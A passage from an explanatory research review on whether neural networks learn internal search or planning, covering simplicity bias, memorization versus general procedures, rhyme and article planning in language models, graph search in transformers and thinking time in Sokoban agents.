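Here *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the learned rule, *n* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors add. Suppose a classifier could tell water birds from land birds by the photograph's background or by the bird's shape. The background rule takes 100 bits and adds 0.5 bits per photograph, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The background rule has the lower total, *L* + *nD*, below 2,250 photographs, and the shape rule does above that.

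The researchers tested the theory on images of handwritten digits that also contained a color and a watermark. The color was an easy but unreliable clue to the right answer, while the watermark was informative but using it required a lot of memorizing. As the data grew, the networks switched clues in the order the theory predicted.

If networks behave this way, more data makes them more likely to learn complicated rules. The single maze is a special case because the stored route and the path-finder both give perfect answers. *D* is zero for both, so only description length matters, however long training lasts. The maze therefore isolates the preference for short descriptions, but few real tasks are like it.

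### What "short" means for a set of weights

A network stores its procedure in its weights, and whether a short program needs only a few weights, or only small ones, depends on whether the network can repeat its own steps.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a close connection for networks that apply the same layers in a loop, with an expandable memory and weights of limited precision. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total weight that can compute it approaches:

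*K* / log₂ *K*

Each unit is the smallest nonzero weight, raised to the same power as the weights in the total. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 units. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The result implies that in a looped network, the best solution under the right amount of weight decay is close to the shortest program.

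However, the proof is about the best possible solution and does not show that training finds it. Musat also looked at whether drawing the weights at random would favor short programs, and the partial results were negative. At very large network sizes, random draws produced either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything.

Many networks, including ResNets, have no loop and pass information through a fixed series of layers. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects a measure of a ResNet's weights to the number of basic operations in the smallest circuit that approximates a function. The connection is loose. If a circuit with 1,000 operations would do, minimizing the weight measure guarantees only one with about a million, ignoring constant factors. Jacot notes that a short program may not give a small circuit if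 it runs for many more steps than the length of its description.

Search is exactly that kind of program. A path-finder can use one instruction, "extend every route by one junction", hundreds of times. A looped network stores the instruction once, while a network without loops needs a separate copy for each step. In the maze example, suppose each copy takes 2,000 bits and extends the routes by one junction:

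| Training mazes | Junctions on each route | Stored routes (bits) | Path-finder with a loop (bits) | Path-finder without a loop (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 2,500,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures leave out the bits needed to recognize which maze is on display, and a more efficient path-finder might need fewer steps. Even so, by these figures, lengthening a single maze does not favor search in a network without loops, because each extra junction adds one bit to the stored route and 2,000 bits to the path-finder. Search can become the simpler option only if there are more mazes.

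This fits the conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, and if training a ResNet does favor small circuits, that bias toward simplicity works against search. The Sokoban-playing DRC, by contrast, uses the same filters on every square and in every round of computation, so it has to learn only once how to extend a route.

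### Networks trained on very few cases

No published experiment appears to have trained a network on one enormous maze and then tested it on others. The nearest evidence comes from agents and transformers trained on small sets of levels or tasks, and most of them memorized what they trained on.

The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels, and the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues still memorized their training tasks when there were 16,384 of them. Each task was a list of eight numbers, so the network relied on a table of 131,072 numbers when a one-line formula would have handled every task.

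Neither result refutes the single-maze claim, which applies only if the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough. The CoinRun agents may have had plenty of room to memorize. In the regression experiments, memorizing also gave a lower training error than the formula, an advantage it doesn't have in the maze. But the results suggest that ordinary training puts only weak pressure on networks to find short descriptions, at least until the list they would have to store becomes very long.

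### Why networks stop memorizing

Transformers switch from memorizing to a general procedure when they are trained on enough tasks. This may be because the general procedure is simpler, or because the network learns it faster.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, models the choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The log-odds that a network memorizes are:

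η = γ*t*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here *t* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the error is with memorizing than with the general procedure, and Δ*K* is how much more complex memorizing is. The constants α and γ describe how fast the network learns from data. Early in training *t* is small, so the difference in complexity outweighs the difference in error and the network uses the general procedure. As *t* grows, the lower error counts for more, and the network eventually switches to memorizing. More tasks make the memorized list longer, which raises Δ*K* and delays the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling Δ*K* with everything else fixed would make the network use the general procedure for four times as long.

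To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote code for each method, ran several compression programs on the code and its data, and used the smallest result. They then fitted three constants for each kind of task: α, γ and a power that adjusts the complexity values. In regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns, the preference for memorizing that their model predicted correlated at 0.98 or higher with how closely the transformer's answers resembled memorizing. They also found that wider networks memorized more, as if complexity were penalized less in them. This is relevant to the opposite effects that model size is expected to have.

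The explanation based on speed comes from *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024). A small transformer was given a sequence of 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a copy of one item whose label it had to predict. It could memorize the label of every item in the training set, or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. It memorized when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to find and copy when the set had far more.

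Whether the network memorized items or looked them up seems to have depended on which it learned first, rather than on how much it had room to memorize. Trained by itself, the part that does the memorizing could memorize sets of 500 to 50,000 items, well past the point where the full network switched. But the time it needed grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time needed to learn the look-up procedure depended instead on sequence length. With few items, the network finished memorizing first, and almost no error remained to train the look-up procedure. With many, it learned to look them up first.

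According to the theory, the number of items at which the network switches should grow as the sequence length to the power 1.43. The researchers measured an exponent of 1.41. They do not rule out that limited capacity matters in other networks.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a longer list is both more complex and slower to memorize. Gibson and colleagues separated them in their Markov-chain experiments by changing only the speed of learning. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the network's architecture, the number of chains needed for the circuit to appear roughly doubled from its usual value of about 94. The lengths of the two procedures had not changed, so the trade-off model could fit this result only with different fitted constants. When the researchers instead sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of each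 chain, the number rose about tenfold.

Capacity seems to matter at the upper threshold, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 7,000 chains. They traced this threshold mainly to the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into predictions. In a simplified model, removing one layer from that part lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

Both learning speed and capacity therefore affect when networks stop memorizing, and neither effect depends on training favoring short descriptions as such. Networks may often learn a short procedure because it is quick to learn, but they can learn a different one instead if the short one is slow to learn.

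### Whether training can reach the shorter procedure

Nguyen and Reddy also found a case where training often missed a good short procedure. When every sequence contained exactly 50 items with each label, far fewer networks learned to look up the answer, even though doing so was as simple and accurate as before. In random sequences, one label is usually slightly more common, and the missing label is slightly more likely to be that one. Learning to use this weak clue, which the balanced sequences lacked, had pushed networks toward looking up the answer.

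The induction head in the Markov-chain experiments similarly depends on luck. A simple analysis suggests that neither of its two parts helps without the other, but Gibson and colleagues found that slight correlations in the data make each part just useful enough on its own to start developing. When they removed the correlation that made it useful to record the previous state, the part that does so developed more slowly at first.

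Search would usually need more parts than this, including ways to generate options, predict their results and compare them. Some forms of search may still be easy to learn. The DRC builds routes one square at a time, and even a route of two or three squares could help it choose a push, so a half-learned version of this search plausibly improves its play.

### How in-context learning fades

A network can lose the general procedure if training continues, as in the Markov-chain experiments. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this effect by penalizing large weights more heavily in the part of the network that looks up answers than in the part that memorizes. Accuracy on new items rose to nearly perfect and then gradually fell to chance.

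Their explanation is that looking up answers leaves little error, which makes memorizing very slow but does not stop it. Once the network has memorized enough items, the look-up procedure hardly reduces the error further, and the penalty on weights shrinks the procedure's weights away. In their simplified model, in-context learning does not fade without that penalty. This is awkward for the argument that simplicity favors general procedures, because Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on weights as a source of simplicity bias, and here such a penalty removed the general procedure and left the memorized items.

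In the trade-off model, the general procedure fades when the better fit of memorizing outweighs its complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, with enough tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the general procedure. In the urn task, their networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula the switch can also take arbitrarily long if the two methods give nearly the same answers.

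### The information funnel

The information-funnel prediction draws on the fact that a genome holds far less information than the wiring of the brain it builds. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome contains about a billion bits and that the wiring of the human cortex contains at least a million times as many. The genome therefore can't list every connection and has to encode rules for making them. Hubinger and colleagues thought this pressure for compact designs might favor mesa-optimizers.

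Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version in which a small network generates the weights of a larger one. The small network takes labels for two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternate between training the large network on its task, training the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and restarting the large network from the reproduced weights.

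A small network with about 2,000 weights generated a large one with about 600,000 to recognize handwritten digits. The large network was right 94% of the time before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. On color photographs of ten kinds of object, a network compressed 92-fold was right 76% of the time before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

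The researchers also tested whether the compressed weights helped with a new task. A network that started with weights from the digit task learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The first two layers from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers, and the compressed versions helped more than direct copies of the original layers. The last two layers made learning worse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes genomic bottlenecks as a form of Occam's razor that helps networks generalize and transfer what they learn.

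These experiments measured accuracy, learning speed and transfer, but not whether the networks searched. Image recognition would be a poor test of the prediction anyway, because a network can classify a photograph well without comparing plans.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to recurrent networks on memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last several digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones. Each network is a chain of identical modules, and a small network generates the connections from each module to the next. This required far fewer trainable weights when the modules were large, and networks with small modules were more robust to random changes in their connections.

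They did not look for search either, but they found that the connections were very similar from one pair of modules to the next when the small network generated them, and unrelated when they trained the connections directly. A funnel can therefore lead a network to reuse one step many times, which would remove much of the extra complexity of search in a network without loops. To test the prediction itself, researchers would need to train otherwise similar agents with and without the funnel on a planning task such as Sokoban, then compare the plans inside them.

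## Model size and planning in language models

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected a network's size to affect search in two opposite ways. A larger network has more room for a search algorithm, but a smaller one is under more pressure to find compact policies, and they counted search as one.

If planning depends mainly on whether a model has room for it, small models should not plan, and planning should appear and strengthen as models grow. If pressure to compress matters more, small models should plan in cases where larger ones have stored the right responses. If both effects operate, planning might increase with size for a while and then decline. To detect the compression effect, researchers would have to compare models that do a task equally well, since a small model that fails has learned neither to plan nor to recall the right responses.

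Earlier experiments hinted at each effect. Larger Sokoban agents generalized better, while wider transformers memorized more in tests of in-context learning. Language models offer more evidence because developers often release the same design in several sizes.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave their five Qwen-3 models descriptions of 458 professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether each model continued with "a" or "an". The right article was "a" in 353 cases, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

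The smaller models could often produce the right answer but did not use it to choose the words before it. In a second task, the prompt described five dogs, four of which had left, and ended with "Now there". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly continued with "are" and then gave the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion or more parameters always continued with "is".

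This result is a problem for the compression argument, because planning is the compact solution here. A model already has to learn that someone who handles financial records is an accountant, and one more rule, for choosing the article from the noun, would cover every description. The smallest models were under the most pressure to compress, yet they learned an even simpler rule that is usually right. The 2019 argument compares search only with a full list of correct responses and leaves out rules that are short but slightly wrong.

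In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right, and strengthening those features made models much more likely to write "an" in cases they had got wrong. Neither change did much where the right answer was "a", which the models write by default.

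Strengthening the noun features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models already had a link from noun to article, but they did not always activate the noun early enough. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The comparison suggests that this kind of planning is easy for training to reach, although models of different sizes are not stages in the training of one model. A model that activates the noun early only some of the time already makes fewer mistakes than one that never does, so training can improve the mechanism in small steps.

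The trend was weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few had active features for the planned noun, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish. The result was clearer in Chinese, which uses measure words before nouns, much as English uses "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the features for the planned noun in one with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases at the low end of the size range and 52% at the high end.

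Performance depended on training as well as size. Base models, which lack the later training in following instructions, did slightly better with "an" than finished models of the same size but much worse with "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the "is" task involves arithmetic, a focus of the later training.

### Planning a rhyme

A model needs to look only one word further ahead to choose an article. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied planning over a whole line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

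The candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about rain, injecting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green".

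These results show that a language model can plan a line, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we don't know what size of model the result describes.

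Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending directed its attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match.

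To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but the changes did not help set up the new rhyme. With its features still strengthened, the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

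The larger models did show some planning over shorter distances. In a few of their couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active early enough to bring about the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also strengthened features like this while the models continued children's stories. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the feature's word, with a coherent phrase leading up to it, about 10% of the time, more often than the smaller models did.

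Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters and also included Qwen-3 models. The two studies differ mainly in how much they required for a model to count as planning. In Maar and colleagues' test, a model has to restore a missing rhyme without seeing the first line, and even a slight influence of the rhyme on the earlier words is enough to pass. A model with no plan might also pass if it kept writing until a rhyming word fitted and then ended the line, because the words just before the ending would suit the rhyme.

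Their editing experiments are harder to explain this way. When they steered a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model toward words ending in "-ight", its line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the new rhyme affected the line from the third word on.

### Stored plans that a model does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what models store about a coming rhyme with what they use, in 14 models from three families. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break and, for comparison, at the first word of the new line. The probes' advantage at the line break grew with model size in every family. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, there was no clear advantage in models up to eight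 billion parameters, but there was in the largest ones.

Ma and Rui then patched in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it, and counted how often the model switched to the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
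| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1 | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3 | 70 | 75% | 2% |

The results for the last word mostly reflect whether a model can rhyme, because replacing all the activity at a word is much like replacing the word itself. The line break is a better test of planning, and only the largest Gemma model relied on the activity there. About halfway through that model's 62 layers, a few attention heads (the units that move information between positions) carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing what five of these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer.

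The largest Llama model is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma model but made almost no use of the line break. Size therefore predicted how much information about the rhyme a probe could find, but not whether the model used it. Architecture or training may explain the difference. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also counted only the final rhyme, so it is unclear whether the rhyme stored at Gemma's line break shapes the words leading up to the rhyme as well.

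Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar gap in a storytelling task. Probes of a model's activity at the end of the prompt could often predict which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence. But when the researchers copied in activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. They doubted that the model was planning, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" fits a cat as well as a fox.

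They also found that the Qwen-3 models used different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and concluded that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. In their view, a model learns to plan for a particular task if the task is simple enough for its capacity, is common in the training data and has enough effect on the training error. Larger models plan more because they have room for more of these mechanisms. This fits the capacity prediction but is nearly the opposite of the compression argument, in which one short procedure replaces many special cases.

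The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any model in these experiments. They may routinely do the kind of short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen could bring about only 10% of the time in a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Preparing for later words

A model may hold information about later words without having computed it to help predict them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for the presence of such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the next token because it will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever the model computes for the next token also happens to be useful later.

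Pre-caching is possible because a transformer can use its computations from earlier tokens. When it makes an error on the tenth token, ordinary training adjusts the weights partly according to how the computations at the first nine contributed. Wu and colleagues removed this part of the adjustment to train what they called a myopic model, which learned to compute at each position only what helped there. If myopic models do much worse than ordinary ones, ordinary models must benefit from pre-caching.

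The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching was almost essential. The network read a series of random numbers. At each step, it had to output either the current number or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers *x*. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can compute one at each step and add up the stored results later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

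The results on ordinary text were very different. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not look back at earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which suggests that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models do more pre-caching. However, they started from models already trained the ordinary way, so the disruption of switching methods may explain part of the gap.

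*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a study of Gemma 2, supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The study trained a linear probe on Gemma's internal activity to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The probe relied less on features that owed more to pre-caching. So in ordinary text, a probe's success at predicting later tokens is weak evidence that the language model prepared for them.

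Pre-caching is also different from the planning that Hanna and Ameisen measured. A representation of "accountant" helps a model choose "an", the next word, so even myopic training would reward it. Conversely, the network that stored sines for later was not planning its output. Both pre-caching and planning increased with size in these experiments, but one could increase without the other.

### Learning to search a graph

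Rhymes and articles are easy to study, but neither clearly requires search. Finding a path through a graph does, at least when no shortcut works. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs of points joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path between them. The difficulty depended on how many steps it had to look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

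Randomly generated graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it needed to look five steps ahead. A six-layer network became nearly perfect when trained on graphs in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work.

By tracing its computations, they found that the network had learned a method they call path-merging:

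1. For each point, the network stores a set of other points that it can reach from there.
2. An attention layer combines this set with the set stored at a point on its edge. If A reaches B and B reaches C, the set for A now includes C.
3. Later layers repeat the step for all points at once. The sets can cover two steps after one merge, four after two and eight after three.
4. The network uses the merged sets to choose a next point that leads to the goal.

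The learned version was less efficient than this, because the network did not always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

Networks became much less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew. For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random starting points, all with eight layers and the same width. On the largest graphs, almost none had succeeded after 236 million examples. The researchers then tried wider networks on graphs of up to 31 points. These reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relationship to how much training they needed to find the good one. The researchers concluded that simply making transformers larger would not give them robust search.

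The problem with 31 points seems to lie in finding the solution during training. Small networks had enough capacity to represent it, and extra capacity did not help training find it. However, the experiment does not fully support the conclusion about scale, because the main test varied width at only one graph size, while the reach of path-merging depends on the number of layers. Theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests that the necessary number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Saparov and colleagues also allow that much larger models, a gradual progression from easy graphs to hard ones, or transformers that reuse their layers in a loop might do better. Letting the network write out intermediate steps did not remove the difficulty with larger graphs.

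### Whether next-token training discourages planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, blame teacher forcing, the way language models are usually trained. The model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong, and this can teach it a shortcut.

Their example is a graph in which several separate chains lead away from a central point, with the goal at the end of one chain. The model reads a list of the links and writes the path from the center to the goal. During training, the model is shown the correct first step, so it can find each later step by looking up which link continues from the current point, without considering the goal. This shortcut removes most of the training signal that could have taught the model to look ahead, which only the first step requires. With five chains, a model that had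 learned only the shortcut would choose the right one a fifth of the time.

The task is easy to solve by starting at the goal and tracing the chain back to the center. But a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, both failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without seeing the correct earlier tokens, fixed the problem in some settings.

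Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on star-shaped graphs like these, but it had to output only the next point, so it had no revealed answer to copy from. It learned well enough to do reasonably well on their other specially designed graphs. This supports the view that the shortcut caused the failure, since transformers can learn the necessary look-ahead when the shortcut is unavailable.

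Teacher forcing does not always prevent a model from preparing later steps. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's activity before its first output token contained about the tokens that followed. When networks produced strings from an artificial grammar, this activity was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, it was also informative about much later tokens, even in networks with ordinary next-token training. The measurement does not establish that the networks used this information.

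Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also have slowed the development of planning in the Qwen-3 models. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the correct "an" and the model can continue as if it had planned, so the failure to plan causes an error on only one word. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own output to encourage planning more strongly, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

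### Whether planning a word is search

In the "accountant" example, the description already determines the noun, and the noun determines the article. The model has to work out the noun first, and its representation of that planned noun causally affects which article it writes. But nothing suggests that the model searches by considering several nouns and comparing their consequences.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming comes closer to search, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and the model used "habit" instead when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit". But to search, the model would also have to evaluate the two words, for instance by estimating how good a line it could write ending in each. They did not show that it did this. "Rabbit" may simply have been more active because the first line mentions a carrot.

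The case that the path-merging network searches is much stronger. The network works out where the available branches lead and chooses one that reaches the goal. The goal is part of the input, so the same procedure works for any goal the user supplies. That makes it more flexible than the regression networks, whose objective was built into a fixed formula. The path-merging network had only six layers and was far smaller than even the smallest Qwen-3 model. Its training data rewarded looking many steps ahead and offered no easy shortcut, which seems to have mattered more than its size. That fits the condition Hubinger and colleagues attached to their prediction about capacity, that training must favor search.

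## Memory, thinking time and penalties on computation

The path-merging network had to answer after six rounds of computation, however large the graph was. A network with memory can save a half-finished search and continue it at the next step, so Hubinger and colleagues expected memory, or statefulness, to favor mesa-optimizers. Their simple example was a recurrent network, and their extreme one, still hypothetical in 2019, was a network that kept its memories from one episode to the next.

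The prediction about time penalties applies the same reasoning in reverse. If training penalizes a network for computing, it favors working out useful rules in advance and storing them in the weights over leaving the network to search.

### Three limits on thinking time

Experiments that bear on these predictions have used quite different limits on computation.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
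|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers for each output | The longest chain of computation behind that output | Work that a network with memory carries over to later outputs |
| A reward penalty for each step in a game | The number of steps the agent takes to finish | Computation within each step |
| A penalty on the length of written reasoning | The number of tokens before the answer | Computation within each token |

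The 2019 argument is about a penalty on all the computation a network does, and none of these limits is quite the same as that. An agent penalized for every step can still plan as much as its layers allow during the moves it has to make anyway, so the penalty might even encourage more planning per move. Similarly, a language model penalized for every written token might do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

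### Agents with and without memory

The clearest comparison comes from the September 2026 study by Anokhin and colleagues, who trained pairs of Sokoban agents with similar designs. One agent in each pair kept its internal state from move to move, while the other reset it at every move. They held the computation per move roughly constant and varied whether it went to more layers in sequence or to more and wider modules in parallel. The table gives the share of new levels solved after 50 million training steps, using the best arrangement they found for each number of layers.

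| Layers | Small budget, with memory | Small budget, without memory | Large budget, with memory | Large budget, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 3% | 96% | 5% |
| 2 | 92% | 31% | 98% | 53% |
| 4 | 93% | 60% | 99% | 78% |
| 8 | 86% | 75% | 96% | 92% |
| 16 | 79% | 73% | 89% | 93% |

A one-layer agent without memory solved almost nothing, and a larger budget barely helped. It lacked a long enough chain of computation, which either memory or more layers can supply. At 16 layers with the large budget, the memoryless agent did slightly better than the agent with memory. Anokhin and colleagues mention that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train.

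They were also concerned that their main design, a type of LSTM, has components that are useful mostly to a network with memory. So they repeated the comparison with a simpler design whose two versions differed by only one connection, and memory again reduced the number of layers needed. Memory had a similar effect on language models. A two-layer model that carried its state from token to token predicted text about as well as a 16-layer model that did not.

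These results are good evidence for the first half of the 2019 argument, that memory gives a network useful time to compute. They are less informative about the second half, that the network will use this time to search. Anokhin and colleagues looked for plans only in the agents that had memory. Of these, an eight-layer agent began each level with a more complete plan than a one-layer agent. The one-layer agent narrowed the gap over the next few moves but did not close it.

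A network can form a plan without any memory. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a ResNet, which starts its computation over at each move. The probe predicted the directions of future box moves with a score of 84.5 out of 100, close to the 86.4 they got for the DRC on harder levels. The plan developed from layer to layer but did not improve as the level went on, as we would expect in a network that carries nothing over between moves. A DRC with memory but only one layer scored 72.3, and its plan was less reliable for distant moves. The ResNet had about three times as many weights as this small DRC, so the comparison is not a fair test of memory. But it shows that enough layers can make up for a lack of memory in planning as well as in performance.

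### Walking in circles

The full-sized DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a cycle can only lower its score unless the extra time is useful.

The time spent circling does seem to help the agent plan. The researchers compared each move in a cycle with a move made at the same point in another level, when the agent was not circling. On hard levels, the probe for box moves scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 in the matched cases, so the agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. The plan then improved faster than usual. The probe's score rose by 0.96 points per move during cycles and 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.0 squares per move instead of 1.4.

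The agent also circled less when it got thinking time in another way. When the researchers made it stand still for six thinking steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the cycles in its first five moves disappeared. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk in a circle and instead gave it as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the circle. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long.

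The delay can prevent a bad early push. In one level, the agent normally pushed a box in a way that blocked another box from its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a different order and solved the level. In the levels it could solve only with the extra time, it had been putting the first box on a target about four steps too early.

The network may not represent that it is pacing, although Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing purposeful. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 out of 100, while always answering "yes" would have scored 13. Training might have produced a habit of making harmless moves whenever no good push was ready, without any part of the network comparing the benefit of more time with its downside.

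### Changing the price of waiting

The original agent could not choose to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with an extra action that does nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a wait was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, the agents waited more and walked in circles less. The total number of waiting and circling steps stayed roughly constant, and the share of levels the agents solved varied between 60% and 70%.

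The experiment confirms that most of the circling was a way to gain time, because agents replaced it with waiting when waiting carried a smaller penalty. It also shows that a network can learn to accept a penalty in exchange for time to think. It doesn't rule out that time penalties affect planning.

Halving the penalty for waiting, to 0.05 per step, reduced the total loss from delay by much less than half, because training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step. The 10 points for finishing a level were worth about 4.0 if they were 30 steps away and about 3.55 if they were 34 steps away. A four-step delay therefore lost roughly 0.45 points through discounting, in addition to 0.4 in penalties. Halving the penalty saved 0.2 of those 0.85 points, less than a quarter. If the agents responded to the total loss from delay, they had only a modest reason to take more time.

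The researchers also measured how the agents used their steps, but not how much each version planned internally. To test the 2019 prediction, they would need to vary the penalty on every step, from zero up to a level where it outweighs the benefit of extra thinking, and compare the plans in the resulting networks.

Weak evidence suggests that the size of the penalty may not matter much. Guez and colleagues report a penalty of 0.01 per step, a tenth of the later figure, yet extra thinking time helped their agents about as much, by around 5% compared with 4.7%. But the two groups trained their agents separately, and the 2019 paper has known misprints in its parameter counts, so its penalty figure may also be unreliable.

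Most of the benefit from forced thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. The benefit then held up on hard levels, but on medium-difficulty levels it slowly declined after about 200 million steps. We would expect this decline if training gradually replaced deliberation with ready-made rules for the easier puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the network developed better heuristics for when to think.

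### Written reasoning as memory

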